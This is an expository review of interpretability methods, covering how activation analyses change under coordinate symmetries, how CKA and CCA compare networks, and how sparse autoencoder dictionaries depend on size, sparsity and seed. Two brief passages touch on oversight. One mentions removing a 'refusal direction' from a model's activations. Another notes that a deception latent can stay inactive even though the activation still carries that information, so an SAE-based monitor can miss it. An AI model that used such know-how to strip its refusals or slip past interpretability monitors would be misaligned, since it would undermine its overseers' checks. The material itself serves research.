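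A similar switch can happen with a single vector. Andy Arditi and colleagues found a vector related to a model's refusal of requests and used it in two ways. They added it to activations, which makes its length matter, and they removed each activation's component along it, which depends only on its direction. Both interventions worked, and they presented the results as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues object that this conclusion is stronger than either experiment supports. The objection seems fairly mild, since any vector determines a direction, but it does mean that the removal experiment gives no evidence that the vector's length is significant.

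### Angles between keys

In an attention head without rotary position embedding, any invertible change of key coordinates leaves the head's output the same if the queries change to compensate. These changes form a much larger group than the similarity transformations, which preserve angles, so angles between keys are not properties of the function the model computes.

Suppose two tokens have the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose cosine is 0. A shear that adds each key's second coordinate to its first turns them into (1, 0) and (1, 1), whose cosine is 0.71. The compensating change to the queries subtracts each query's first coordinate from its second. The query (2, 3), which gave the two tokens attention scores of 2 and 3, becomes (2, 1). The new scores are 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2 and 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, the same as before.

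Rotary position embedding rules out this shear, but angles can still change. It groups the coordinates into pairs, and Yao and colleagues show that each pair can have its own scale. For example, the keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0) have a cosine of 0. Doubling the first pair in every key changes these two to (2, 0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, −1, 0), which have a cosine of 0.6. Halving the first pair in every query then keeps all the attention scores the same.

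This affects KeyDiff, a method that saves memory on long texts by discarding some of the stored keys, based on the cosines between them. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that it works. But two sets of weights that compute the same function could lead it to discard different tokens, so the angles between keys can't be the full explanation of its success. They suggest measuring how much attention scores would change if one key replaced another:

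d(k₁, k₂)² = E[(q·(k₁ − k₂))²]

The average runs over the queries q that occur. If (2, 3) is the only query in the shear example, the original keys differ by (1, −1) and d² is (2 − 3)² = 1. After the shear, the keys differ by (0, −1) and the query is (2, 1), so d² is again 1.

### Counting dimensions

Activations for a passage of text usually vary at least slightly in almost every available direction, so their exact rank is a poor measure of how many dimensions matter. Counting those dimensions requires a cutoff, which column-permutation parallel analysis sets by comparing the data with scrambled copies.

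The method starts with a matrix X that has one row per token and one column per hidden coordinate. It subtracts each column's average and computes the variance along each principal direction. It then shuffles the values within each column separately, which breaks any relationship between columns, and computes the variances again. After many shuffles, the cutoff for the largest variance might be the 95th percentile of the largest variances in the shuffled copies, and the cutoffs for the second largest and so on are set the same way. The analyst counts components from the largest down, stopping before the first one whose variance doesn't exceed its cutoff.

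Karasan shows why this count isn't invariant under rotation. Rotating X preserves its variances along the principal directions but changes its columns, and the method builds the scrambled copies from the columns. If S is the covariance matrix of the data, the average covariance matrix of the copies is diag(S), which is S with its off-diagonal entries set to zero, and the diagonal of S depends on the coordinates.

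Consider data that vary along only one direction, with variance λ. If that direction is a coordinate axis, X has a single nonzero column. Shuffling that column only reorders its numbers, so the scrambled variance is also λ, the real variance doesn't exceed the cutoff, and the count is 0. A rotation can turn the direction into (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), which splits the variance among three columns as 4λ/9, 4λ/9 and λ/9. Shuffling these columns separately breaks the correlation between them, so the largest scrambled variance is usually not far above 4λ/9. The real variance is still λ, which now exceeds the cutoff, so the count is 1. Karasan proves that this happens whenever there are at least 40 tokens and the cutoff is the 95th percentile.

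Shuffling more times wouldn't help, because that would only make the estimate of each coordinate system's own cutoff more precise. Karasan also proves that no scrambling procedure based on X alone can keep the values in every column, treat all rotations alike and change the covariances between columns. For example, drawing random data from a normal distribution with the same total variance treats all rotations alike but doesn't keep the columns' values.

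To see how much this matters in practice, Karasan used the count in a test of whether a retrieved passage contains the evidence needed to answer a question. The count determines a subspace of the passage's activations, a score measures how much of the answer's activations lies in that subspace, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or no. The experiment used five open models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters and questions from three domains, including financial filings and scientific papers. Karasan rotated each model's hidden coordinates in five ways, adjusted the weights to compensate and checked that the outputs stayed the same. Across models, domains and rotations, this gave 75 comparisons, each with 100 passages.

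In the median comparison, the count changed for 79% of the passages and the decision for 26%. Random shuffling doesn't explain these changes, because when Karasan reran the analysis on four of the models with a new seed and no rotation, 74 of 1,200 counts changed and none of the 1,200 decisions did.

The scoring procedure also divided each column by its standard deviation. This gives every column the same variance in any coordinate system, but it makes the real data's variances along the principal directions depend on the coordinates, which complicates the explanation. Karasan therefore ran a version that only subtracted the averages. The real data's variances along the principal directions then stayed the same up to rounding error, so any change in the count had to come from the scrambled copies. The count still changed for 1,141 of 1,200 passages.

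The 79% includes every change, however small. The median change was 2 components, against a typical count of 39, which hardly matters if the count is only a rough description. The changed decisions are more serious, although some of them may come from a general shift in the scores, because Karasan kept the thresholds from the original coordinates. Checking whether the passage with the evidence scores higher than its partner without it requires no threshold. The order of the two scores reversed for a median of 10% of questions.

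Karasan tested two other scores that depend only on inner products between activations, which rotations preserve. They changed by less than one ten-millionth under rotation and distinguished the two kinds of passage about as well as the original score. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their medians were 0.70 and 0.71, compared with 0.70 for the original. The probability that the model gave to the answer, which can be measured without examining the activations, scored 0.69 on the same scale.

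### Comparing two networks

Networks are harder to compare because each has its own coordinates, and often a different number of them. Let X and Y contain two networks' activations for the same n inputs, with one row per input and the mean subtracted from each column.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the columns of X and a weighted sum of the columns of Y that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. An invertible linear map changes the weights needed to form each sum but not the set of possible sums, so the CCA score stays the same under any such map.

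Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the networks' tables of inner products between inputs, XXᵀ and YYᵀ. Its linear version is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Rotations preserve inner products, and a common scale factor cancels, so CKA ignores both. It doesn't ignore the stretching of single directions, because directions with more variance count for more.

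Suppose Y has a single neuron, and X has an exact copy of that neuron plus an unrelated one with the same variance. CCA gives 1 because the copy is perfectly correlated with the original, while CKA gives 1/√2, or about 0.71. If the unrelated neuron's activations become ten times larger, CCA still gives 1 but CKA drops to about 0.01.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argue for CKA in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* because variance carries information. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions where its inputs vary most, and networks trained from different starting weights develop similar high-variance directions. A score that is unchanged by every invertible linear map discards this information.

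They also prove that when a layer is at least as wide as the number of inputs, such a score is the same whatever the networks have learned. Suppose one network represents two inputs as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another represents them as (5, 1) and (2, 3). Some linear map takes (1, 0) to (5, 1) and (0, 1) to (2, 3), so the score is the same as it would be for two identical representations. This holds for any n inputs whose activations are linearly independent in both networks, which requires at least n dimensions.

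Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, while the average CCA correlation did so only 1.4% of the time. The gap may be specific to that kind of network, because in transformers all the scores did reasonably well and one version of CCA was among the best.

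SVCCA, a common variant of CCA, first discards the directions with little variance. Which directions those are depends on the choice of units, so a linear change of coordinates can alter SVCCA's score even though it can't alter CCA's. Yao and colleagues use SVCCA to show why one has to check a whole analysis and not just its last step.

CKA has the opposite weakness, since at some sites it is sensitive to coordinate changes that don't affect what the network computes. In a ReLU layer, where single neurons have no fixed scale, one such change, the rescaling in the example above, moves CKA from 0.71 to 0.01. CKA's invariances are better suited to a residual stream that permits rotations than to ReLU neurons or attention keys.

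### Do networks converge on one representation?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their best-known evidence compares vision models with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they found the ten nearest images in the vision model's activations and the ten nearest captions in the language model's, then measured how much the two sets overlapped. Better language models tended to overlap more with vision models.

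Yao and colleagues point out that the truth of the hypothesis depends on the choice of symmetry group, which the hypothesis doesn't specify. If every invertible linear map counts as a change of description, the result of Kornblith and colleagues applies, and any two networks with at least 1,024 dimensions can agree perfectly on 1,024 images. If only isometries count, all distances have to match, which is too much to expect of networks with different widths and training objectives. The interesting versions of the hypothesis use groups between these two extremes, and recent studies that seem to contradict one another have mostly tested different versions.

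In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, then recomputed the scores to see how high they would be by chance. The chance level of CKA rises with a network's width. It also rises with depth, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs. After correction for chance, the correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and language ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on their overall geometry.

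Even the overlap between models' nearest neighbours depends on the number of inputs in the collection. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement with larger collections. With ten neighbours, the overlap was 0.135 on the original 1,024 pairs and 0.008 on 15 million. In a small collection, the nearest match to a car may be the only other vehicle. When there are many cars, a vision model's nearest matches may be cars in the same pose, while a language model's are captions about the same make of car. The overlap stayed stable when the neighbourhood grew in proportion to the collection. The models therefore group inputs into similar broad categories but arrange the inputs within those categories differently.

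In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) looked for agreement between models beyond local neighbourhoods. For each model, they joined all the inputs into a tree with the smallest possible total length, then checked which links two models shared. More capable models shared more links, even after correction for chance. When shared links also had to be similar in length, agreement weakened and the trend flattened.

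*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks these criteria by strength. Two models that agree on all distances also agree on the order of the distances, and models that agree on the order have the same neighbours and the same tree. The reverse implications do not hold, so models can share neighbours and still get a low CKA score. In the paper's reanalysis of some of the evidence, about 88% of the tree links that vision and language models shared joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so the tree adds little to a comparison of single nearest neighbours.

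They also found that the correction for chance can distort a trend when applied to the best pair of layers. For the LLaMA-1 language models, it changed the rank correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. With layers fixed in advance, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four model families they tested. This weakens the case against convergence in overall geometry, and Shi and colleagues regard the question as open.

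Data preparation can matter even more than the choice of score. Huh and colleagues capped unusually large coordinate values before comparing activations, because transformers have outlier coordinates. Neighbour overlap and CKA don't change when activations are rotated, but capping acts on each coordinate separately, so the result of the whole procedure can change. Shi and colleagues compared results with and without capping for the middle layers of the BLOOMZ language models. With capping, the scores' rank correlations with model size were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. Without it, they were −1.00 and −0.92. This is one model family at one depth, but the same models appeared to converge or diverge depending on whether the values were capped.

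### The weights that training produced

A natural objection to the symmetry argument is that nobody uses the rotated or sheared models. Training produces one set of weights, and its angles and lengths are facts about the model that people run. Yao and colleagues accept this, but reply that these are facts only about those weights and the procedure that produced them. To attribute them to anything more general, an analyst has to show that they stay the same across seeds and training runs, which Yao and colleagues say analysts rarely do.

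Training can determine the coordinates of a code even when other coordinates would give the same function. Shi and colleagues studied a linear autoencoder, which multiplies its input by a matrix E to get a code and then multiplies the code by a matrix W to reconstruct the input. If E and W are single numbers e and w, perfect reconstruction requires only that e·w = 1, so e = 10 and w = 0.1 work as well as e = w = 1. Gradient descent in very small steps keeps e² − w² at its starting value, so the scale of the code depends on the starting weights. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removes this dependence by favouring weights of equal size. The same applies to the relative scales of the directions in a longer code, which affect CKA.

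Without weight decay, none of the 48 pairs of runs at any finite sample size came within 0.01 of a perfect CKA score. With weight decay, pairs agreed reliably when there were at least 4,096 training examples. Larger image networks were less sensitive to weight decay. With 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs agreed reliably about which inputs were neighbours even without it, contrary to what Shi and colleagues had predicted. Coordinates that are arbitrary in principle may therefore be fairly reproducible under a given training procedure, though checking this requires repeated training runs.

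## Dictionary size in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns directions that can rotate with the activations, so the choice of axes matters much less than it does for single neurons. But the analyst must choose how many directions the dictionary can contain, and a larger dictionary does not simply keep the directions of a smaller one and add more.

### What the analyst sets

For an activation h, the SAE's encoder computes a value zᵢ for each latent. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its value and adds up the results to get ĥ, an approximation of h:

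z = σ(W_enc·h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec·z + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the latents' directions. The function σ turns negative values, and in some designs small positive ones, into zero. In the original design, training minimises the average of

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty. The analyst sets the penalty's weight, λ. The directions have length 1 because otherwise doubling every direction and halving every value would halve the penalty without changing ĥ.

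The analyst chooses the dictionary size (the number of columns in W_dec), the activation function σ, and the sparsity level, usually stated as L0, the average number of latents active on a token. With ReLU, λ controls L0 indirectly. TopK keeps the k largest values for each input and sets the rest to zero, so the analyst fixes L0 directly and needs no penalty. BatchTopK keeps an average of k values per input across a batch, and JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold and sets values below it to zero.

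### Finer latents and new ones

The best-known effect of a larger dictionary is splitting, in which several more specific latents replace one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an example that Trenton Bricken and others found in 2023. A small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A larger SAE had three: for letters in base64, digits in base64 and ASCII text encoded in base64. These cases produce somewhat different activations, so three directions fit them better than one.

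Feature splitting can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Both are easy to recognise, and the pair might be more or less useful than a single latent, depending on the purpose.

A larger dictionary can also contain latents for things a smaller one misses. Leask and colleagues trained SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents on the same activations, and only the larger one had a latent for the phrase "make sure". The nearest directions in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with this latent. On inputs that activated it, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 on other inputs. The larger SAE's error rose less, from 2.23 to 2.52.

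If increasing dictionary size only split existing latents and added new ones, it would change only the level of detail, and results from a larger dictionary would never contradict those from a smaller one.

### Blue squares

Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, and gives each of the six values its own direction, at right angles to the others. The activation for a blue square is the blue direction plus the square direction.

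A dictionary with six latents can match these directions. Two latents are active on each input, each with a value of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. A dictionary with nine latents can have one latent for each combination. The blue-square latent's direction then lies halfway between the blue and square directions, and that latent alone reconstructs the activation exactly with a value of √2, about 1.41.

| Dictionary | Latents | Active per input | Error | Penalty |
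|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2λ |
| Combinations | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1.41λ |

The second dictionary has the lower loss, so training favours it once the SAE has room for nine latents. Limiting L0 directly also favours it, because it uses one active latent where the first dictionary uses two. Combining features into one latent in this way is called composition. The larger dictionary has no latent for blue or for square, although the network represents both. An analyst who reads it as a list of the network's concepts will report nine concepts that the network doesn't represent separately.

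### Latents with holes

Absorption occurs when one concept implies another. The word "short" starts with S, so an SAE with latents for "short" and "starts with S" would normally activate both on that word. It can lower the sparsity penalty by adding the S direction to the "short" latent and leaving the "starts with S" latent inactive. The reconstruction is the same, but the "starts with S" latent no longer activates on every word that starts with S.

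Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features and an SAE with four latents. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently. The researchers then changed the data so that feature 1, present in 5% of inputs, occurred only with feature 0, present in 25%, which left feature 0 alone in 20%. With one latent for each feature, the average penalty for these two is 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30, times λ. Absorption reduces it to 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27, times λ, and the SAE learned this solution.

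They found the same pattern in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models. Latent 6510 in one of these SAEs looks like a good detector of tokens that start with S, but it does not activate on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activates instead. Its direction is only about a fifth as aligned with a linear probe for S as latent 6510's, but its activation on "short" is about five times latent 6510's usual activation, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction. Removing latent 1085 sharply reduced the model's preference for S when asked for the word's first letter. Removing only the part of latent 1085 orthogonal to the probe had no significant effect, so the reduction came from the component along the probe.

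To measure how common this is, Chanin and colleagues looked for tokens where the probe identified the first letter correctly but none of the SAE's latents for that letter activated. They counted a case as absorption if one other latent aligned with the probe and had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. The absorption rate is the number of absorption cases divided by the number of tokens the probe classified correctly. It was higher in SAEs with 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, and higher when fewer latents were active per token.

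In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) put the highest average absorption rates in this experiment at about 0.35. They note that the measure relies on three hand-set thresholds, has no estimate of false positives and covers only spelling. Chanin and colleagues think it is more likely to undercount absorption than overcount it, because it misses cases where several latents absorb a concept together. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and no width or sparsity level removed it.

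### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues asked whether any dictionary size gives canonical units, meaning a set that is unique (there are no alternative versions), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They trained eight SAEs on one layer of the language model GPT-2 small, doubling the dictionary size each time from 768 to 98,304 latents, and also used two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

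Their first method, stitching, moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. For each latent in the larger SAE, they found the highest cosine between its direction and any direction in the smaller SAE. If this was below 0.7, they called the latent novel and added it to the smaller SAE. Otherwise they called it a reconstruction latent. Adding a reconstruction latent would represent the same information twice, so they linked all pairs of latents with a cosine above 0.7 and replaced each linked group in the smaller SAE with its counterpart from the larger one.

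Between the two smallest SAEs, 657 of the larger one's 1,536 latents had no close counterpart, and adding the novel latents reduced the reconstruction error by almost 10%. The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete. By alternating additions and swaps, Leask and colleagues could move step by step from 768 latents to 12,288, with the error falling on average at each stage. (SAEs of the same size also differ, but much less: 94% of latents had a counterpart above the threshold.)

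Some reconstruction latents were close to several latents in the smaller SAE, which suggested that they were combinations of those latents. To test this, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of the GPT-2 SAEs. It had 2,304 meta-latents, with an average of four active for each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E.

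The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Given only descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled those of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. Leask and colleagues conclude that small dictionaries are incomplete and that the latents in large ones can be decomposed further, so no single size provides canonical units.

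The evidence that SAEs are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that their latents aren't atomic. Adding a novel latent measurably improves the reconstruction, whereas the meta-SAE only describes decoder weights and, as Shi, Li and colleagues point out, doesn't test activations or interventions. It therefore shows that the Einstein direction is partly a sum of more general directions, but not that the network builds its representation of Einstein from them. The meta-SAE's dictionary size is also a choice, so there is no more reason to think its 2,304 meta-latents are atomic than to think the original latents are.

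Stitching also depends on a cutoff for cosine similarity. Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma because those values best separated helpful additions from redundant ones. A latent whose best match has a cosine of 0.5 therefore counts as novel in GPT-2 but not in Gemma. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) proves that two latents can have identical directions and never be active on the same input, even if both SAEs reconstruct perfectly. In the two smallest GPT-2 SAEs, similarity in direction did mostly match similarity in activity, with an R² of 0.87 for cosines above 0.5, but another pair of SAEs would need its own check.

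### Why splitting is not evidence against hierarchy

Splitting doesn't necessarily reveal how the network represents concepts. A latent for dogs can give way to latents for separate breeds even if the network has a general concept of a dog. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows why by working out which dictionaries can minimise the loss.

Suppose a dictionary has a "dog" latent and a "labrador" latent that is active only when "dog" is. Adding a little of the dog direction to the labrador latent, and lowering the dog latent's value on labradors to compensate, reduces the penalty without changing the reconstruction. This is always possible because the dog latent's value is positive on every labrador. If "labrador" were sometimes active without "dog", the dog latent's value would have to go below zero on those inputs, which the SAE doesn't allow.

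An optimal dictionary therefore never contains a latent that is active only when another is active, unless the two latents have the same direction. Splitting avoids this by replacing "dog" with breed latents that are never active together, and absorption avoids it by turning "dog" into "dog, but not a labrador". A network with perfectly hierarchical concepts would produce the same kinds of latents, so an analyst can't use them to determine whether the network has a hierarchy.

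Splitting also has no natural stopping point. Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and two latents lie along the axes, with values of 3 and 4 and a penalty of 7λ. A single latent pointing at the activation reconstructs it with a value of 5 and a penalty of 5λ. With an unlimited dictionary, the loss is lowest when every activation has a latent pointing at it, and activations share a latent only if they lie in the same direction from the decoder's bias. Shi, Li and colleagues describe a related result by Aleksandar Makelov and others, who drew data from two round clusters in 100 dimensions. A thousand randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best possible pair, although the data had no structure finer than the two clusters.

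Dorrell checked the rule on an SAE trained on GPT-2 activations for English web text. None of the 14 million pairs among its roughly 3,700 sufficiently active latents broke the rule. Some pairs did break it when the same SAE was run on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. On French Wikipedia, for example, a latent for French loan words was active every time a grammatical latent for "as" or "like" was. The text used to examine two latents can therefore affect whether they look like a general concept and a special case of it.

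The theory covers the loss but not the limits of a particular encoder, and its conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Training may also end far from the optimum. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports this result from an experiment that the mathematician Lionel Levine had specified in advance. The data were sums of 256 known directions in 64 dimensions. Plascencia varied the dictionary size (128, 256 or 512), the sparsity penalty, and how many features occurred only together with a parent feature.

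A dictionary counted as recovered if every true direction had its own latent with a cosine of at least 0.95. A merge was a latent that combined two true directions, and a split was a true direction with two or more closely matching latents. None of the 200 runs that followed the specification, or the 3,300 more that used a faster training method, produced a recovery or a merge. Splits appeared only with 512 latents, in 5 of 20 runs under the original specification. Doubling the dictionary from 256 to 512 latents raised the share of true directions with a close match, but only from 0.1% to 3.6%.

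The SAEs still reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but the share of latents that were active was 10 to 28 times the share of true features that were active. The experiment used the original ReLU design without newer refinements, and its data were denser than in many toy models where recovery succeeds. It does show that very low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the latents match anything in the data.

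### When the sparsity level is wrong

Dictionary size and sparsity level interact, because a tight limit on active latents increases the incentive to combine concepts during training. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied artificial data with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. With an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the true features. With an L0 of 5, every latent included parts of features that tended to occur with its own and subtracted parts of features that tended not to. The paper suggests that in a language model, a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative amount of Harry Potter. In the artificial data, an L0 of 18 also produced mixtures, though many latents remained correct.

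The incorrect dictionary at an L0 of 5 had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while the true dictionary restricted to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting error against sparsity, which here would lead them to reject the true dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that training moves an SAE away from the true dictionary when L0 is too low, so more training doesn't help. An SAE that started with an L0 of 2 still had many incorrect latents after they raised its L0 to 11, whereas one that started at 20 recovered.

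Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so the paper looks for a sign that latents are mixing features. Latents that share parts of the same features point in more similar directions, and in the artificial data the average absolute cosine between latents was lowest at the correct L0. On Gemma 2 2B, the L0 chosen this way coincided with the best performance on tests that predict known concepts from a few latents. The paper concludes that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0. This method gives analysts a better reason than habit for choosing a sparsity level, although calling an L0 "correct" assumes that the network has a definite list of features to recover.

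### Nested dictionaries

Since a larger dictionary can lose general concepts, one remedy is to train small and large dictionaries together. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, ordered 65,536 latents and required the first 2,048 to reconstruct the activation alone, then the first 6,144, and so on through five sizes. The loss adds up the errors:

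L = Σₘ ‖h − ĥₘ‖²

Here ĥₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. If the latent for "short" comes after the first 2,048, those 2,048 latents have to represent the word without it, so their reconstruction error increases if the "starts with S" latent doesn't activate.

They compared this design with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 latents active per token:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
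|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

As Bussmann and colleagues increased the dictionary from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, the nested SAE improved or stayed level on almost every measure, while other designs often got worse. This is good evidence that part of the dependence on dictionary size comes from the training objective and is avoidable. The nested SAE took about 50% longer to train.

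Matryoshka sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't make the dictionary canonical, because the analyst still chooses the nested sizes. Shi, Li and colleagues object that the nesting imposes a hierarchy in advance instead of establishing that the network uses one. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the design also doesn't fully remove the known problems of SAEs, so the paper looks for ways to reduce redundancy further.

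### Choosing a size, or another unit

Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and using the one that suits the task. In their tests, the best size for predicting a concept from a single latent varied between datasets. *Med-SegLens* (2026), a study of networks that outline structures in medical images, compared dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as wide as the activation. It used 16 because the smallest dictionary gave broad latents and the largest gave fragmented ones, many of which were never active. *ELROND* (2026), which studies an image generator, used a dictionary the same width as the activation because larger ones left most of their latents unused.

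It is reasonable to choose a dictionary size that suits the task. A monitor that has to catch every mention of a topic needs broad latents that activate on all of them, while someone searching for unexpected behaviour may prefer thousands of narrow ones. But being useful for one task doesn't show that the latents are units the network itself uses. An analyst who tries five sizes should report having done so and test the chosen one on fresh data.

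The other reply is to match whole dictionaries instead of single latents. Suvorikova and colleagues do this by dividing each latent's average squared activation among its counterparts. Suppose the base64 latent splits into latents for letters, digits and ASCII text, which account for 60%, 30% and 10% of this quantity. In their idealised model of a split, the method returns exactly these shares. The old latent's activity has a similarity to each new latent's activity equal to the square root of the share, about 0.77, 0.55 and 0.32, so a cutoff of 0.7 would find only the letters latent. In a complete dictionary, a latent's shares also depend on the other latents that match the same counterparts, which makes them harder to interpret.

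*HiPACE* (2026) also uses a larger unit, a family of concepts such as a general term and its special cases. It predicts how a dictionary will divide the whole family, then tests the prediction on new families. The prediction doesn't require a unique dictionary, and the paper leaves open whether one exists.

Some concepts may not be single directions. Shi, Li and colleagues review evidence that networks arrange the days of the week in a circle within a two-dimensional plane. An SAE covers the circle with many latents, each responding to one part of it, so a researcher who describes the latents one by one can miss the circle. If researchers can name a concept in advance, they can use a supervised direction, such as a probe, which doesn't require a dictionary. The survey describes a comparison on 500 concepts in which supervised directions detected the concepts better than SAE latents did. The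 SAE's advantage is that it can suggest concepts nobody thought to look for.

### Claims that hold at every size

A linear probe works directly on the activations, so dictionary size cannot affect what it finds. Chanin and colleagues' probes identified first letters better than the corresponding latents of any Gemma Scope SAE, wide or narrow. The claim that the first letter is linearly available in these activations therefore holds whichever SAE the analyst uses.

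Some statements about the reconstruction as a whole are nearly as robust. If w is the probe's direction, the latents' combined contribution to the probe's reading is

Σᵢ zᵢ·(dᵢ·w)

where dᵢ is the direction of latent i. Absorption moves part of this sum from one latent to another, as it did from latent 6510 to latent 1085, but leaves the total unchanged if the reconstruction and the decoder's bias stay the same. Reports of the total are therefore safer than reports of one latent's share.

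A claim that a model has N features depends on the dictionary size used to count them. *ELROND* counted the latents that were active on at least one of 50,000 examples, with 32 latents active per input. It found 1,497 in a dictionary of 2,048 and 9,228 in a dictionary of 65,536. The count grew more slowly than the dictionary but was still rising at the largest size, so neither figure is the number of features in the model.

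The claim that a concept is one feature also fails, since a first letter took three latents in one of Bussmann and colleagues' SAEs and one in the other. An analyst can still say that the concept has a single latent in a specified dictionary. The most dangerous inference is that a concept is absent because its latent is inactive. A latent for deception may be inactive because a more specific latent has absorbed that case, and the activation can still contain the information the analyst was looking for.

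## Random seeds in sparse autoencoder training

Two SAEs of the same size, trained on the same activations, can learn different dictionaries if they start from different random weights. A research question can call for a particular dictionary size, but not for a particular seed. If a latent appears in only one dictionary, the analyst has to find out whether the other SAE missed something or described the same activations in another way.

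### Matching one dictionary to another

An SAE's latents, like a network's hidden units, have no natural order, so comparing latent 12 in one run with latent 12 in another is meaningless. The analyst first has to decide which latents correspond, usually by measuring the cosine similarity between their decoder directions.

There are two common ways to pair latents. Nearest-neighbour matching gives each latent in run A the closest latent in run B, even if another latent in A already has it. One-to-one matching uses each latent only once and picks the pairing with the highest total cosine, which a standard procedure called the Hungarian algorithm can find. Suppose these are the cosines between two latents from each run:

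| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, for an average cosine similarity of 0.85. One-to-one matching pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, for an average of 0.6. If a match requires a cosine of at least 0.7, the first method matches both A1 and A2, while the second matches only A1. The methods can therefore disagree when one run uses two latents for something that the other run represents with one. On real SAEs, they have given almost the same results.

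An average cosine also doesn't show what share of latents match. An average of 0.54 could mean that about half the latents recur exactly and the rest are unrelated, or that every latent is 57 degrees from its match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) therefore reports the average, the share above 0.7 and a stricter count.

The average similarity between dictionaries should also be compared with chance, because among thousands of random directions, the one nearest to a given latent will have a cosine above zero with it. Liu derives this chance level mathematically in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*. In a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113, TopK SAEs from different seeds reached an average nearest-neighbour cosine of 0.73, which was 2.44 times the chance level of about 0.30. The reconstruction loss levelled off by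 epoch 20, but agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. Stopping training when reconstruction stops improving may therefore produce a dictionary that depends more on the seed than necessary.

### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of a feedforward layer in Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Training used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the initial weights differed. They matched the two SAEs' decoder directions one to one, then did the same for the encoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings paired it with the same latent in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of latents were shared. In an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on a feedforward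 layer of the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

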